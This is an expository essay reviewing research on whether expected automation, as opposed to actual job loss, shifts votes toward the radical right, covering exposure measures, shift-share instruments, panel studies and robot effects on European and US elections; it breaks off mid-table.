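# Does anticipated automation shift votes before any jobs are lost?

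## Exposure, expectation and job loss: what the studies measure

Industrial robots spread through the factories of rich countries from the early 1990s. Over the same decades, computers took over much clerical work, and firms moved other jobs to countries with lower wages (offshoring). Many economists and political scientists who have studied how these changes affect elections report that the places and workers most affected give more votes to the populist radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to elites. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) reports this for robots in fourteen Western European countries.

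A result of this kind does not show what the voters were reacting to. Some of them had already lost a job, hours or pay by election day, which is realized displacement. Others still had the job and expected to lose it. An anticipation effect is a change in a vote or policy preference that an expected loss causes before it occurs. If anticipation effects are large, the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) could shift before any layoffs show up in the statistics. Separating the two requires knowing what each study measured, and most measures in this literature record neither fear of loss nor actual loss.

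### From a working machine to a lost job

Automation can affect a voter in five stages. First, a technology exists that could do part of the worker's job. The worker then comes to expect harm from it, an employer adopts it, and the worker's tasks, hours or pay change. Finally, the worker loses the job.

These stages do not always happen in the order listed. A worker may first think about a machine on the day it arrives, or may worry for years about one that does not work yet. Many jobs go through only some of the stages and never disappear. Automation can also reduce employment without anyone losing a job. Anelli and colleagues cite German research in which robots left fewer manufacturing jobs for new entrants to the labour market.

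Exposure is how much a technology could affect a person's occupation, industry or region, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Perceived risk is a worker's own estimate, when asked, of the chance of losing a job to technology. Six measures recur in the research.

| Measure | What it records | Stage it captures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine-task score | How much of an occupation's work follows fixed rules | Technology exists |
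| Automation probability | Whether machines could do the whole job, now or fairly soon | Technology exists |
| Offshorability | Whether someone in another country could do the job | The offshoring equivalent of "technology exists" |
| Robots per 1,000 workers | Robots that firms have installed | Adoption |
| AI occupational exposure | Overlap between what AI can do and what the job requires | Technology exists |
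| Perceived risk | The worker's own answer | Expectation |

None of the six covers the last two stages, changes in pay and job loss. Measuring these requires separate data on wages, hours or layoffs, which many voting studies lack for the people whose votes they observe.

### One bank clerk, six readings

A hypothetical bank clerk works as a teller in the mornings and processes small loans in the afternoons. The clerk's prospects look very different depending on which of the six measures is used.

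Routine work is work made of repeated, rule-following tasks, the kind that computers and robots took over first. To score it, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, took 96 job descriptors from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and sorted them into routine, abstract and service tasks. Their index divides the routine score by the sum of the other two. The European job classification files tellers under customer service clerks, and that group comes out low on routine tasks and high on service tasks. By this measure the clerk looks fairly safe, which is a little odd for someone who counts banknotes and checks balances. The recipe matters here. In the appendix to the later, published version, Goos, Manning and Salomons switched to an index built from an older US source, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles:

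Routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(abstract) − ln(manual)

"Manual" in this index means coordination of eye, hand and foot. The index no longer has a separate service component, although the clerk in the draft scored highly on serving customers.

The best-known automation probabilities come from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Together with machine-learning researchers, they marked 70 occupations 1 or 0, giving a 1 only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job. They then fitted a statistical model relating those marks to nine O*NET descriptors of dexterity, creativity and social skill, and used it to produce a probability for all 702 occupations. Tellers and loan officers both score 0.98, but loan officers were among the 70 hand-marked jobs, while the figure for tellers is the model's extrapolation. The model's results sometimes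 contradicted the hand marks. Waiters, for example, were marked as not automatable but received a probability of 0.94. Frey and Osborne make "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," though readers often take these probabilities as the chance that a worker will be replaced.

Offshorability is how easily a job could move abroad, whether or not it has moved. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked 817 US occupations on a scale from 0 to 100, largely by judgement. Jobs whose workers have to be near a particular US work location, such as taxi drivers and child care workers, scored 25 or less. The clerk's morning work at the counter seems to belong in that group, while the afternoon work looks more like credit analysis, which Blinder classed as offshorable.

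Other researchers have built competing measures of offshorability, which disagree on whether customer service clerks are easier or harder to offshore than average. Goos and colleagues put five of these measures on a common scale, where zero is the average occupation and one unit is a standard deviation. The clerks score −0.27 on a count of actual offshoring cases in Europe, −0.25 on ratings by trained coders, and −0.69 on an index of how little face-to-face contact a job needs. But they score +0.75 on an index of how little decision-making a job needs, and +1.23 on an index of how little it requires presence on site. The negative scores deserve more trust, because in Goos and colleagues' comparison the coders' ratings and the face-to-face index tracked the actual cases best, while the on-site index was, if anything, negatively related to them.

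The clerk's exposure differs again when researchers measure it with robot counts. The International Federation of Robotics supplies these counts by country and industry, and Anelli and colleagues use the figures for eleven industries that together make up manufacturing, so banks add nothing to the total. But researchers usually assign robots to regions, so the clerk gets the same figure as everyone else in the region, which is high where cars are made and close to zero in a tourist resort.

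Studies of exposure to AI usually start with scores by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who compared the abilities an occupation requires with what AI applications can do. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) uses these scores to study British graduates. Credit and loans officers rank fourth from the top, at 1.440, and fitness instructors rank last, at −2.670. Loan work is therefore highly exposed on both this index and Frey and Osborne's, but the two indices disagree about other occupations. Roofers have an automation probability of 0.90 in Frey and Osborne's index but are among the occupations least exposed to AI. Lawyers are in Frey and Osborne's low-risk group but rank fifteenth from the top for AI exposure. Two papers about how "workers at risk from automation" vote may therefore be about different people if they use different indices.

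The last measure, perceived risk, requires asking the clerk. The answer may reflect a memo from head office, a newspaper story or a pessimistic temperament, and it need not match any of the scores above. Surveys from the period of robot adoption seldom asked people directly about their own risk. Anelli and colleagues use a 1997 question about whether new technologies would increase or reduce the number of jobs in general, not whether they threatened the respondent's own. They estimate an average answer for each occupation, so the clerk would be assigned the average for clerks in 1997.

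Any score attached to a current occupation has a further defect. Suppose the bank closes the branch and the clerk finds work as a janitor. On Frey and Osborne's list the clerk's automation probability drops from 0.98 to 0.66, so the person whom technology has just harmed now appears safer than before. If the clerk stays unemployed there is no current occupation to score. Anelli and colleagues get round this by predicting the occupation a person would probably have held in the labour market of the early 1990s:

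Individual exposure = national growth in robots × Σⱼ Pr(occupation j | age, gender, education, region) × θⱼ

Here θⱼ is the automation threat to occupation j, and the sum runs over all occupations. The displaced clerk keeps a high score, and a similar person who never lost a job also has one, so a vote model based on this measure cannot be used to distinguish between them.

### Why exposure does not imply harm

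In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) define exposure to AI as the working time that current technology could save. A bank that saves a third of a clerk's time can employ fewer clerks, process more loans with the same staff, or give the clerk other work. Murugan and colleagues cite a large call centre where generative AI raised the number of customer problems solved per hour by 15%, with the biggest gains among less experienced workers. Those workers were exposed to AI, and at least by that measure it helped them.

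Bank tellers are the standard historical case. Cash machines took over a central part of their job, and many people expected the job to disappear. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, quotes the economist James Bessen on what followed. An urban branch that had needed about 21 tellers now needed about 13, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, and demand for tellers rose. This is good evidence that exposure need not end in job loss, but the outcome depended on expansion. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, a bank needs about 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Where customers bank by phone and branches close, that growth no longer offsets the smaller staff at each branch, so the case is poor evidence that tellers are safe now.

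Goos and colleagues borrow an illustration from Paul Krugman. A hamburger takes one bun and one patty. If a new method halves the labour needed per patty, hamburgers get cheaper and people buy more of them. Bun-makers gain jobs even though a bun takes as much labour as before, and patty-makers lose fewer jobs than they would if hamburger sales had stayed the same. Total employment may still fall. The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price, which no exposure score measures.

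A feasible technology may also go unused. Frey and Osborne list cheap labour, regulation and public resistance among the factors that slow adoption, but their probabilities leave all of these out. Averaging over tasks does not solve the problem either, because two jobs can have the same share of exposed tasks, yet one may still need a worker because its remaining tasks are a bottleneck.

Exposure scores still help predict where a technology spreads. Across countries, Murugan and colleagues find that an increase of 0.10 in their national exposure score, which runs from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, is associated with roughly twelve times as much use per person of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But the share of white-collar jobs and national income predict adoption about as well, and after controlling for both, the exposure score adds almost nothing. This is a concern for anyone who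 uses such scores to explain votes, because office workers and graduates vote differently from other people for many reasons, and an AI exposure score may partly measure whether someone belongs to those groups.

### The shift-share formula

Nobody counts robots region by region in most countries. Researchers estimate regional exposure with a shift-share design, which combines a region's past industry mix (the shares) with industry-wide changes (the shifts). Anelli and colleagues take theirs from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work on the United States. Leaving out the subscripts for country and year, it reads:

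Exposure of region r = Σⱼ (Lᵣⱼ / Lᵣ) × (ΔRⱼ / Lⱼ)

Lᵣⱼ is the number of workers in industry j in the region, and Lᵣ is the total number of workers in the region. ΔRⱼ is the national increase in robots in that industry, and Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce. All the worker counts date from before the robots arrived, because later counts would reflect the jobs that robots had removed.

With invented numbers for two regions:

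| Industry | Share of workers, Region A | Share of workers, Region B | New robots per 1,000 workers in the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 20% | 2% | 20 |
| Food | 10% | 20% | 1 |
| Everything else | 70% | 78% | 0 |

Region A's exposure is 0.20 × 20 + 0.10 × 1 = 4.1 robots per 1,000 workers. Region B's is 0.02 × 20 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.6. Real figures are much smaller. In Anelli and colleagues' data, the average yearly increase is 7.6 robots per 100,000 workers. The researcher then checks whether a party did better in regions like A than in regions like B in the same country and election. Comparing within one election removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole country that year, such as an unpopular prime minister.

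Region A's exposure of 4.1 comes from a formula that allocates national robot purchases according to past employment, so it would be the same even if the region's car plant had bought no robots. Everyone in Region A also gets the same number, whether they are a welder who was laid off, a welder worried about losing their job, or a bank clerk. The measure captures robot adoption, which Anelli and colleagues calculate over the two years before each election. If votes then shift, the change may have come from people who lost work, people who saw others lose work and feared being next, or neighbours whose town had changed around them.

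### What an instrument adds

Comparing Region A with Region B can mislead if something else affects both robot adoption and voting. Firms buy more robots in good times. If voters also prefer mainstream parties in good times, the comparison will understate any link between robots and support for the radical right. Strong local unions could also distort the comparison, since they may affect both a firm's investment and its workers' votes.

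An instrument is a variable that predicts exposure but has no other connection to the vote. Anelli and colleagues base theirs on robot adoption in other countries. They keep each region's old industry shares but replace the home country's robot figures with the average change in the same industry abroad. Suppose car makers in the other countries added 15 robots per 1,000 workers and food producers added 2. Region A then scores 0.20 × 15 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.2, and Region B scores 0.02 × 15 + 0.20 × 2 = 0.7. The study uses these scores to predict actual exposure, then relates votes only to the predicted part. The argument is that a boom in the home country's car industry cannot have caused robot purchases across the rest of Europe, so the predicted part should reflect technical progress common to all the countries.

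The argument fails if some other shock hit the same industries everywhere. For example, if a surge of cheap imports pushed car makers in every country to automate and also put car workers out of work directly, the instrument would not separate the imports' effect on votes from the robots'. Even a perfect instrument can show only that robots shifted votes, not whether they did so through layoffs or fear of layoffs, because robots cause both.

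### Four outcomes that studies mix

"Political effects" covers at least four things. Party choice is the most common outcome, usually measured by a party's share of the vote or a survey answer about the last election. Turnout is whether people vote at all. Punishing the incumbent means voting against whoever governs, on the left or the right. Policy preferences are what people want the state to do. They include views on compensation policy, which makes up for losses through measures such as unemployment insurance, and restriction policy, which slows the technology or sets conditions on it, for example with a tax on automation.

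A party can increase its vote share without gaining voters if supporters of other parties stay home, so a change in turnout is easily mistaken for a change in party choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters support a radical-right party, giving it 10% of the vote. At the next election, 200 discouraged supporters of other parties stay home. The radical-right party still gets 100 votes, but now out of 800, so its share rises to 12.5%. Election returns alone would make this look like a swing to the right, and surveys restricted to people who name a party would miss the 200 who stayed home.

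Votes against an incumbent party are similarly hard to interpret. The Conservatives governed Britain until July 2024, so a graduate who moved to Labour in 2023 may have wanted more redistribution or may simply have wanted the government out. Inglese measured support for redistribution separately from support for parties among people whose fields of study lead to AI-exposed occupations. After the release of ChatGPT, their support for redistribution rose on two of three measures of exposure. Their support for Labour rose on one of the three, and their support for Reform UK, a populist radical-right party, rose on none. Inglese calls the electoral effects weak and thinks they resemble voting against incumbents.

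Preferences can also change without moving votes in the expected direction. Anelli and colleagues cite two studies in which workers at higher risk of automation want the government to do more about inequality, yet their own results show no gain for left parties. Salience, the weight an issue has when people decide how to vote, may explain part of the gap. A clerk can favour a tax on automation in a survey but vote based on immigration or food prices.

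Researchers have given four main answers to the question of what voters react to, some of them compatible. The first is that workers who fear losing income or standing change their vote while they still have their jobs. The second is that votes shift only after workers have lost jobs, hours or wages. The third is that voters react to economic harm but blame trade and immigrants for it, so they make few demands about machines. The fourth is that the workers most exposed to AI mostly expect to gain from it, which leaves politicians little fear to mobilise.

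## The view that fear of decline is enough to move votes

Most routine workers never lose a job to a machine. Kurer (2019) found in *Routine Workers in an Increasingly Automated World of Work* that only a minority of routine workers in Switzerland switched to other kinds of work, and that retirements accounted for the largest part of the fall in routine employment. As older clerks and machine operators retire, employers hire fewer young ones. Routine workers still make up 25 to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. A group that large could swing an election with hardly any layoffs if its members react to the decline they expect.

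Routine workers do seem to know that technology could replace them. In a survey conducted for the Swiss study, they showed what Kurer calls a surprisingly high awareness of this risk.

### Following workers who stay and workers who leave

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020), the central study for this view, was designed to separate fearing a loss from suffering one. It uses household panels, which are surveys of the same people year after year, from Germany, Switzerland and the UK. The workers it compares all start in routine jobs, so they face a similar threat from automation, and then their careers diverge. Of four bookkeepers, for example, one might keep the job, one might move up to finance manager, one might move down into shop work, and one might become unemployed.

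The bookkeeper who stays is still under threat but has not lost the job, while the new finance manager has escaped the threat. The shop worker and the unemployed bookkeeper have already suffered roughly what the one who stayed fears. The radical right should gain most from those two if votes shift because of actual loss, but if fear is enough, it should gain from the bookkeeper who kept the job.

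Kurer's results fit the fear account. Support for conservative and especially right-wing populist parties comes from workers who think they are slipping in the social hierarchy, and neither unemployment nor acute hardship drives it. Workers who stay in a shrinking occupation find nostalgic and socially conservative appeals more attractive, while those who lose their jobs make demands about work and income instead. In the abstract of an earlier conference version, Kurer put this more strongly, writing that support for these parties "withers as soon as voters leave their routine jobs", whether they leave for something better or worse.

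Workers who move down into worse jobs are the hardest group to explain if losses drive the vote. A bookkeeper who ends up working in a shop has probably lost both pay and status, and on that view should be angrier than a colleague who kept the job. Kurer argues that job paths change how much weight people give to economic demands relative to non-economic ones. People struggling to pay the rent think about money, while those with a steady income have room to worry about status.

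A direct comparison of the four bookkeepers would mislead, because people do not take these paths at random. Suppose 200 routine workers either stay or move up, and that their path has no effect at all on how they vote (the numbers are invented):

| | Younger workers | Older workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in routine work | 50 | 90 |
| Move up | 50 | 10 |
| Vote for the radical right, on either path | 10% | 20% |

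Of the 140 workers who stay, 23 (16.4%) vote for the radical right, compared with 7 of the 60 (11.7%) who move up. This difference arises only because older workers stay more often, not because staying itself raises the radical-right vote.

Kurer uses marginal structural models, which correct for this by giving each person a weight:

Weight = 1 / probability of taking the path the person took, given their history

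Younger workers had a one in two chance of moving up and older workers one in ten, so each younger mover counts twice and each older mover ten times. Older workers had a nine in ten chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts 1.11 times. After weighting, each path contains the equivalent of 100 younger and 100 older workers, and the false effect disappears because radical-right support is 15% on both paths.

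For a fixed trait such as age, an ordinary regression would work as well. Weights are more useful for characteristics that change over time. A bookkeeper's income this year depends partly on having stayed in routine work last year, and it affects the chance of leaving next year. A regression that controlled for income would remove part of the effect of staying, but one that ignored income would compare richer workers with poorer ones. With panel data, the researcher can recalculate the probability every year from the worker's history so far, then multiply the yearly weights together.

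One weakness of the method is that weights can balance only what the surveys recorded. If people who dislike change tend both to stay in their jobs and to vote for the radical right, and no survey question measures that dislike, the estimated effect of staying will include the effect of the dislike. Another weakness is that some estimates depend on few people. In the example, ten older movers carry half the weight of everyone who moved up. Few routine workers become unemployed, so the panel findings on job losers also rest on a small group.

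### Occupations and households

Cross-sectional surveys, which interview each person once, show a similar pattern. In a post on the LSE Business Review blog, Kurer and the political scientist Bruno Palier draw on an article from a journal issue they edited. The article matches voters in eleven West European countries to an automation score for their occupation. As the score rises from 0 to 0.6, the predicted probability of voting for the radical right rises by 3.9 percentage points. The increase appears among people who say they live comfortably on their household income and is slightly steeper among those who say they are coping. The probability does not rise significantly among people who find it difficult to get by, and those in the worst difficulty are more likely to abstain. The article also cites the 2012 French presidential election, in which 35% of socially secure blue-collar workers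 voted for Marine Le Pen, the radical-right candidate, compared with 20% of insecure ones.

The fear account predicts this social profile, but two details weaken the case. The surveys had no question about respondents' own automation risk, so the analysis has to assume that workers sense the risk their occupational score measures. The largest change over the same range of scores is also a 16-point fall in the probability of voting for a major right-wing party, four times the radical right's gain. Neither the major left nor the radical left gains significantly, so some of the voters the major right lost probably abstained. Automation risk seems to reduce support for the major right more reliably than it increases support for the radical right.

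Abou-Chadi and Kurer (2021), in *Economic Risk within the Household and Voting for the Radical Right*, looked at fear of unemployment from any cause and considered the partner's risk as well as the voter's own. They measured risk by the unemployment rate in a person's occupational group, which averages 6.8% for clerical workers and 15.2% for elementary occupations such as cleaning. They linked these rates to about 31,000 survey respondents in eleven countries who lived with a partner. The predicted probability of a radical-right vote is about 6% for people at low risk and over 17% for people at high risk (15% in Abou-Chadi's later essay on the same research). With the respondent's own risk held constant, a partner's risk has a similar effect, raising the probability from 6% to about 15%.

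Abou-Chadi and Kurer found that having one partner whose job was at high risk was enough to make both partners more likely to vote for the radical right. They found no sign that the other partner's job security offset this effect. Among people whose own risk was close to zero, those with a high-risk partner were more than twice as likely to vote for the radical right as those with a low-risk partner. These people had not lost any work themselves, and may never do so, so the finding is good evidence that a threat can affect votes without a personal loss.

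Being unemployed at the time of the survey had no significant effect in the same models. An unemployed cleaner keeps the risk score of a cleaner, so the models roughly compare people with the same kind of job, some in work and some out of it. Abou-Chadi and Kurer conclude that latent threat matters and hardship as such does not, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that hardship has no effect. Its 95% range runs from slightly lower odds of a radical-right vote to odds about 1.5 times as high. In the same model, the gap in occupational risk between clerical and elementary workers is associated with odds about 1.7 times as high. The data therefore make a very large effect of unemployment unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

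A larger problem with using this result to forecast the politics of AI is that an occupation scores high on unemployment risk because many of its members are already out of work. Voters may be reacting to a threat, but that threat consists of other people's job losses. The study therefore cannot show how people vote when a technology frightens them but nobody in their occupation has yet lost a job.

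The household study also does not examine automation. In the LSE post, Kurer and Palier classify clerical work as routine, but not elementary occupations, which have the highest unemployment. The household result therefore depends partly on different workers from the bookkeepers in the panel study. That could be a strength, since two kinds of insecurity lead to the same vote, but it means that one study does not replicate the other.

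Housing offers a cleaner example of threat without loss. *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (Abou-Chadi, 2025) describes research on Germans who had lived in the same neighbourhood for at least five years. Where local rents rose more, people on lower incomes became more likely to support the radical-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), whatever rent they themselves paid. German law protects sitting tenants fairly well, so many of them were paying no more than before, but they now faced the prospect of having to move one day. The research also tracks the same people as local rents changed, which removes the effect of fixed differences in temperament. The weighting in the panel study of routine workers cannot remove the effect of traits that the surveys missed. However, rising rents also bring new neighbours, and some of the reaction may have been to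 them.

### Why a status threat could favour the radical right

The older prediction in political economy is that people who fear losing their jobs want insurance, so they should favour generous unemployment benefits and vote for the left-wing parties that offer them. Some might instead choose a radical-right party that promises to keep immigrants from competing for jobs and benefits, but they too would be voting on policy.

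The alternative explanation is status threat, people's sense that their group or occupation is losing standing in society, even if their income doesn't fall. Abou-Chadi traces the idea of social status to the sociologist Max Weber and describes it as a sense of value that people get from their position in society and that depends on recognition by others. Status affects how other people treat someone and which social circles are open to them. For decades, a routine job in a bank or a factory brought respect, a decent living and some prospect of promotion, but automation makes that future less likely long before it removes the job.

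Unemployment benefits do little about this. They replace part of a lost income, but they cannot restore the esteem that once came with being a bookkeeper, and claiming them may feel like a step down. Radical-right parties offer a return to a social order in which people like the bookkeeper ranked higher. They can offer this without a policy on software, and Kurer and Palier note that they have almost no concrete remedies. Abou-Chadi argues that their voters are not looking for the best labour-market policy. In this account, left-wing parties have come to present themselves as solvers of particular problems, and voters no longer fully trust them to solve those problems.

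If fear of decline moves votes, the reaction should also be strongest in the lower middle class and weaker among the poor, because people need some standing before they can fear losing it. Häusermann (2020) describes that division in *Dualization and electoral realignment*. Manufacturing workers, who traditionally had secure jobs, vote for right-wing populists, apparently because they fear relative decline. Atypical work and unemployment are most common among service workers, who mostly abstain.

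Kurer and Van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, tested a related idea, that people judge their own standing against what their upbringing led them to expect. With German panel data they trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict the occupational status a person would normally reach given their father's education and job and their own childhood circumstances. They then took the difference:

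Status discordance = predicted status − achieved status

A machinist's son whose background predicted a skilled trade but who now works in a warehouse has a positive score, meaning he has fallen short of that prediction, though he may never have lost a job. In the 2017 German federal election, among people with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1 to 2 percentage points more abstention, a similar rise in voting for radical parties, and about 3 points less support for mainstream parties. The baseline for radical voting was about 14%. The link with radical voting appeared mainly among men. Among women it was much weaker, and for radical-right voting Kurer and Van Staalduinen could not distinguish it from zero.

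The direction of the protest vote depended on the father's status. Among people with lower status than their fathers, those whose fathers had low- or middle-skilled jobs leaned towards the AfD, while those with high-status fathers leaned towards the radical left, though these estimates are rough. This split fits the nostalgia argument fairly well, since a return to the industrial economy of the 1960s would offer more to a machinist's son than to a lawyer's son.

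But a shortfall that someone can already see in their own career is a present loss, not an expected one. The German results support the claim that people care about status as well as income, but they provide no direct evidence on whether voters react to a decline that has not yet happened.

### Whether the workers who stay have lost nothing

The same difficulty affects the panel study. Suppose one of the bookkeepers who stay works in an office of forty people. Over ten years, fifteen of them retire and nobody replaces them. Software now handles the invoices that used to need judgement, so the work takes less skill. The bookkeeper's pay keeps up with prices, but the firm's analysts, who once earned about the same, now earn more. Despite these changes, the bookkeeper has never been unemployed and counts as a stayer throughout.

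Kurer acknowledges much of this. *The Declining Middle* argues that routine workers are in relative decline, stable or stagnating while other parts of society catch up or pull away, which partly describes the present. Evidence in *Who is left behind* supports the stronger reading, that voters are reacting to a relative decline that has already happened. It measures people's income relative to others and finds that the economic driver of support for the populist radical right is economic status loss, rather than a worsening of someone's own finances. If that reading is right, the bookkeeper may not be anticipating anything.

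The panel results rule out the simple account that people turn to the radical right because they themselves became unemployed. But they do not separate fear of losing a job from resentment at a decline already under way. The regional robot studies cannot separate the two either, because they start with machines that firms have already installed.

Defenders can answer that it makes little practical difference whether a bookkeeper fears decline or is already slowly losing rank. Neither appears in the unemployment figures, and in both cases votes shift while the job still exists. The cases of the secure partner and the German tenant also suggest that at least some of the reaction is to what people expect to happen.

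For AI, though, the distinction matters because it affects how soon votes could shift. A convincing demonstration or a run of alarming headlines could shift them within months if voters react to expectation alone. But if voters first need to see jobs left unfilled and their own pay fall behind, the political effect could come without any dismissals, but only after employers have adopted the technology and made several years of hiring decisions.

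### Fears for oneself and fears for society

The status account also has to explain why threatened workers do not all vote the same way. In research on 15 European countries, Sophie Borwein and co-authors found that people who feared technology would harm them personally tended to vote for the left. Those who worried about what it would do to society were more likely to support the populist right. This pattern is close to the opposite of what a simple theory of job fear would predict, and it looks rather like the older insurance argument.

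Proponents of the status account can reply that status was never purely personal. Abou-Chadi and Kurer had already written that people often experience economic pressure as concern for their social group, with grievances at least as much about society as about the individual. A machine operator in a secure job who thinks the country no longer values people who work with their hands would report little fear for himself and a great deal for society, and the status account predicts that he will vote for the radical right. It is also unclear what stated fears measure, because political views shape people's answers. A left-wing voter, for example, may be readier to tell an interviewer that employers will use technology against workers. Abou-Chadi and Kurer prefer occupational statistics partly because a voter's politics cannot easily change the unemployment rate among machine operators.

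Both replies have drawbacks. If votes shift because people worry about society, a voter's own risk of automation is a poor guide to who will switch, and most of the studies above rely on some measure of that risk. And a statistic unaffected by people's political views cannot show that a worker is afraid.

Offshoring gives another reason for caution. A job that could move abroad is under a threat that may never materialise. Tobias Rommel and Stefanie Walter found in European survey data that holding such a job affected preferences for left, liberal and centre-right parties but did not raise support for the populist right. Defenders can point out that many offshorable jobs belong to well-educated people who do well out of international trade and have no reason to feel in decline. That is probably right, but if so, a threat to the job is not sufficient, and it has to fall on people who already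 feel that their kind of work is in decline.

Van Overbeke (2024) suggests that workers at risk may instead be voting against whoever is in government. The eleven-country results are compatible with this, because the major right lost much more than the radical right gained. In most of Western Europe, radical-right parties have spent far more time in opposition than in office, so a vote to punish the government and a vote to restore lost status will often go to the same party. Switzerland is an exception, because the radical-right Swiss People's Party has held seats in the national government for nearly all of recent decades. A wish to punish incumbents therefore poorly explains why Swiss routine workers vote for it. If the panel results hold when Switzerland is analysed separately, they count against the incumbent explanation.

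Van Overbeke also found a weaker reaction among protected workers. This seems to conflict with Kurer's suggestion that traditional welfare policy may do little against right-wing populism. Both can be right if the form of protection matters. Rules that make dismissal difficult protect a worker's job and any status that comes with it, whereas benefits are paid only after both are lost. If voters are reacting to a threat to their status, job protection could therefore weaken that reaction even though compensation after the loss does not.

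The fear account also implies that fear's effect on votes should fade. If workers support the radical right only while they are holding on to routine jobs, its pool of potential voters shrinks whenever someone leaves those jobs. Kurer drew that conclusion in the conference abstract, arguing that the hollowing out of the middle need not help right-wing populists in the long term. Kurer and Van Staalduinen think disappointment may fade too, because people born into a stagnant labour market will probably expect less of it.

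## The view that votes move after jobs and wages are lost

Kurer's comparison of workers who stay in routine jobs with workers who leave them covers only people who have had such a job. It leaves out, for example, a man who would have joined the local car plant in 1990 but now delivers parcels because the plant had stopped hiring by the time he finished school. He has no routine job to worry about losing, but compared with a similar man a generation earlier, he has lost a decent wage and a permanent contract.

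On the view that losses drive votes, cases like his explain much of the link between automation and support for the radical right. Its supporters can point to measured economic damage. Anelli and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that each extra robot in a US local labour market reduced employment there by about six workers. Wages also fell, mainly in the bottom half of the pay scale. If votes then shift in those places, the obvious explanation is that people there vote differently because they are worse off.

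### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

In their 2019 working paper, Anelli and colleagues matched robot adoption to the results of 83 legislative elections in 14 countries. They used the shift-share formula to measure each region's exposure over the two years before an election, then compared districts within the same election. One standard deviation more exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, nearly a third of its 5.7% average.

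That figure is the instrumented estimate, which relies on robot adoption in other countries. The plain regression gives only about 0.8 points. If firms buy robots in good times, the plain regression should give a smaller estimate, but more than half of the reported effect still depends on the instrument being valid.

A regional score also treats everyone in a region alike, though robots help some residents and harm others. In the published article, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore study individuals, using surveys from 13 countries about elections between 1999 and 2015. They argue that regional averages hide economic distress and political dissatisfaction that are clearly visible among individuals.

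A person's exposure score is the growth in the number of robots in their country multiplied by their vulnerability. Vulnerability is the average automation score of the jobs that similar people held in the early 1990s. Suppose that, based on those jobs, a man without qualifications has a 60% chance of operating machines (automation score 0.9) and a 40% chance of working in a shop (0.6). His vulnerability is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.78. A woman with a degree has a 70% chance of a professional job (0.1) and a 30% chance of office work (0.9), so hers is 0.34. If the number of robots in the country grew by 10% in two years, their exposure scores are 0.078 and 0.034. With these invented numbers, the working paper's estimate would make the man about 2.4 points more likely than the woman to vote for the radical right.

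The man gets this score even if he now delivers parcels. The score is a rough guide to any one person, because age, gender, education and region predict occupation only modestly well. It gives sensible results for whole populations. The old patterns predict more machine operators and clerks, and fewer cleaners and personal service workers, than the later surveys contain, and these differences roughly match how European employment changed.

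The published article's main estimate, as quoted in Inkstick Media's *Italian job part II* (2022), is that exposure raises the probability of a radical-right vote by 2.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.8%. The effect on support for the radical left is about a third as large. Bocconi University, where the three authors work, reports 3.5 points for the radical right in its press account, apparently because it uses a different comparison. In the working paper, 2.8 points is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, while the university compares people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. If exposure is normally distributed, those people are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, which implies a gap of 3.8 points, close to the university's figure.

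Either figure is a large effect for a party family with about 5% support, but robots may not explain all of it. The working paper's main individual model does not control separately for age, gender and education, because the exposure score already includes them. These traits also affect votes for other reasons. In the same surveys, women are 1.7 percentage points less likely than men to vote for the radical right, even after controlling for age, education and regional robot exposure. Men without degrees might lean towards the radical right even in a country that installed hardly any robots.

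Anelli and colleagues tested this by controlling for the respondent's social class, basic values and views on gay rights. The estimated effect of exposure fell by about a quarter but remained clear. These controls may have removed some of the real effect, since losing work can change a person's class and attitudes. In the published article, the effect also remains after controlling for nativism, traditionalism, globalization and status threat. These tests make it unlikely that cultural differences explain the whole effect, though a direct effect of gender or education could still inflate the estimate.

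### Did robots elect Trump?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, applied a similar regional method to the 2016 US presidential election. Across 3,108 counties, they compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 with the change in robot exposure between 2011 and 2015.

Without controls, one more robot per 1,000 workers is associated with an extra 2.0 points for Trump. Controlling for demographics, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports and the local share of routine and offshorable jobs reduces this to 1.2 points. When Frey and colleagues compare only counties in the same state, it drops to 0.5 points. Their preferred instrumented estimate, with the same controls, is 1.3 points.

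The instrument used for that last number replaces each area's 2011 industry mix with its 1980 mix. This prevents recent local changes in employment from distorting the exposure score. But the robot figures are American, so a shock to car makers across the US could affect both the instrument and the vote. A second instrument uses robot adoption in Europe, which should help with that problem, but in the full model it barely predicts American exposure. Its strength statistic is 1.0, and researchers usually want at least 10. The resulting estimate, 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9, is too imprecise to be useful.

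Frey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if exposure had risen less before the election. They multiplied their preferred estimate by each county's missing robots, gave the corresponding votes to Hillary Clinton, and added up the states. Trump's margins, in percentage points, change as follows, with negative numbers meaning a Clinton win:

| | Actual result | Robot increase 10% smaller | 75% smaller | 95% smaller |
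| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
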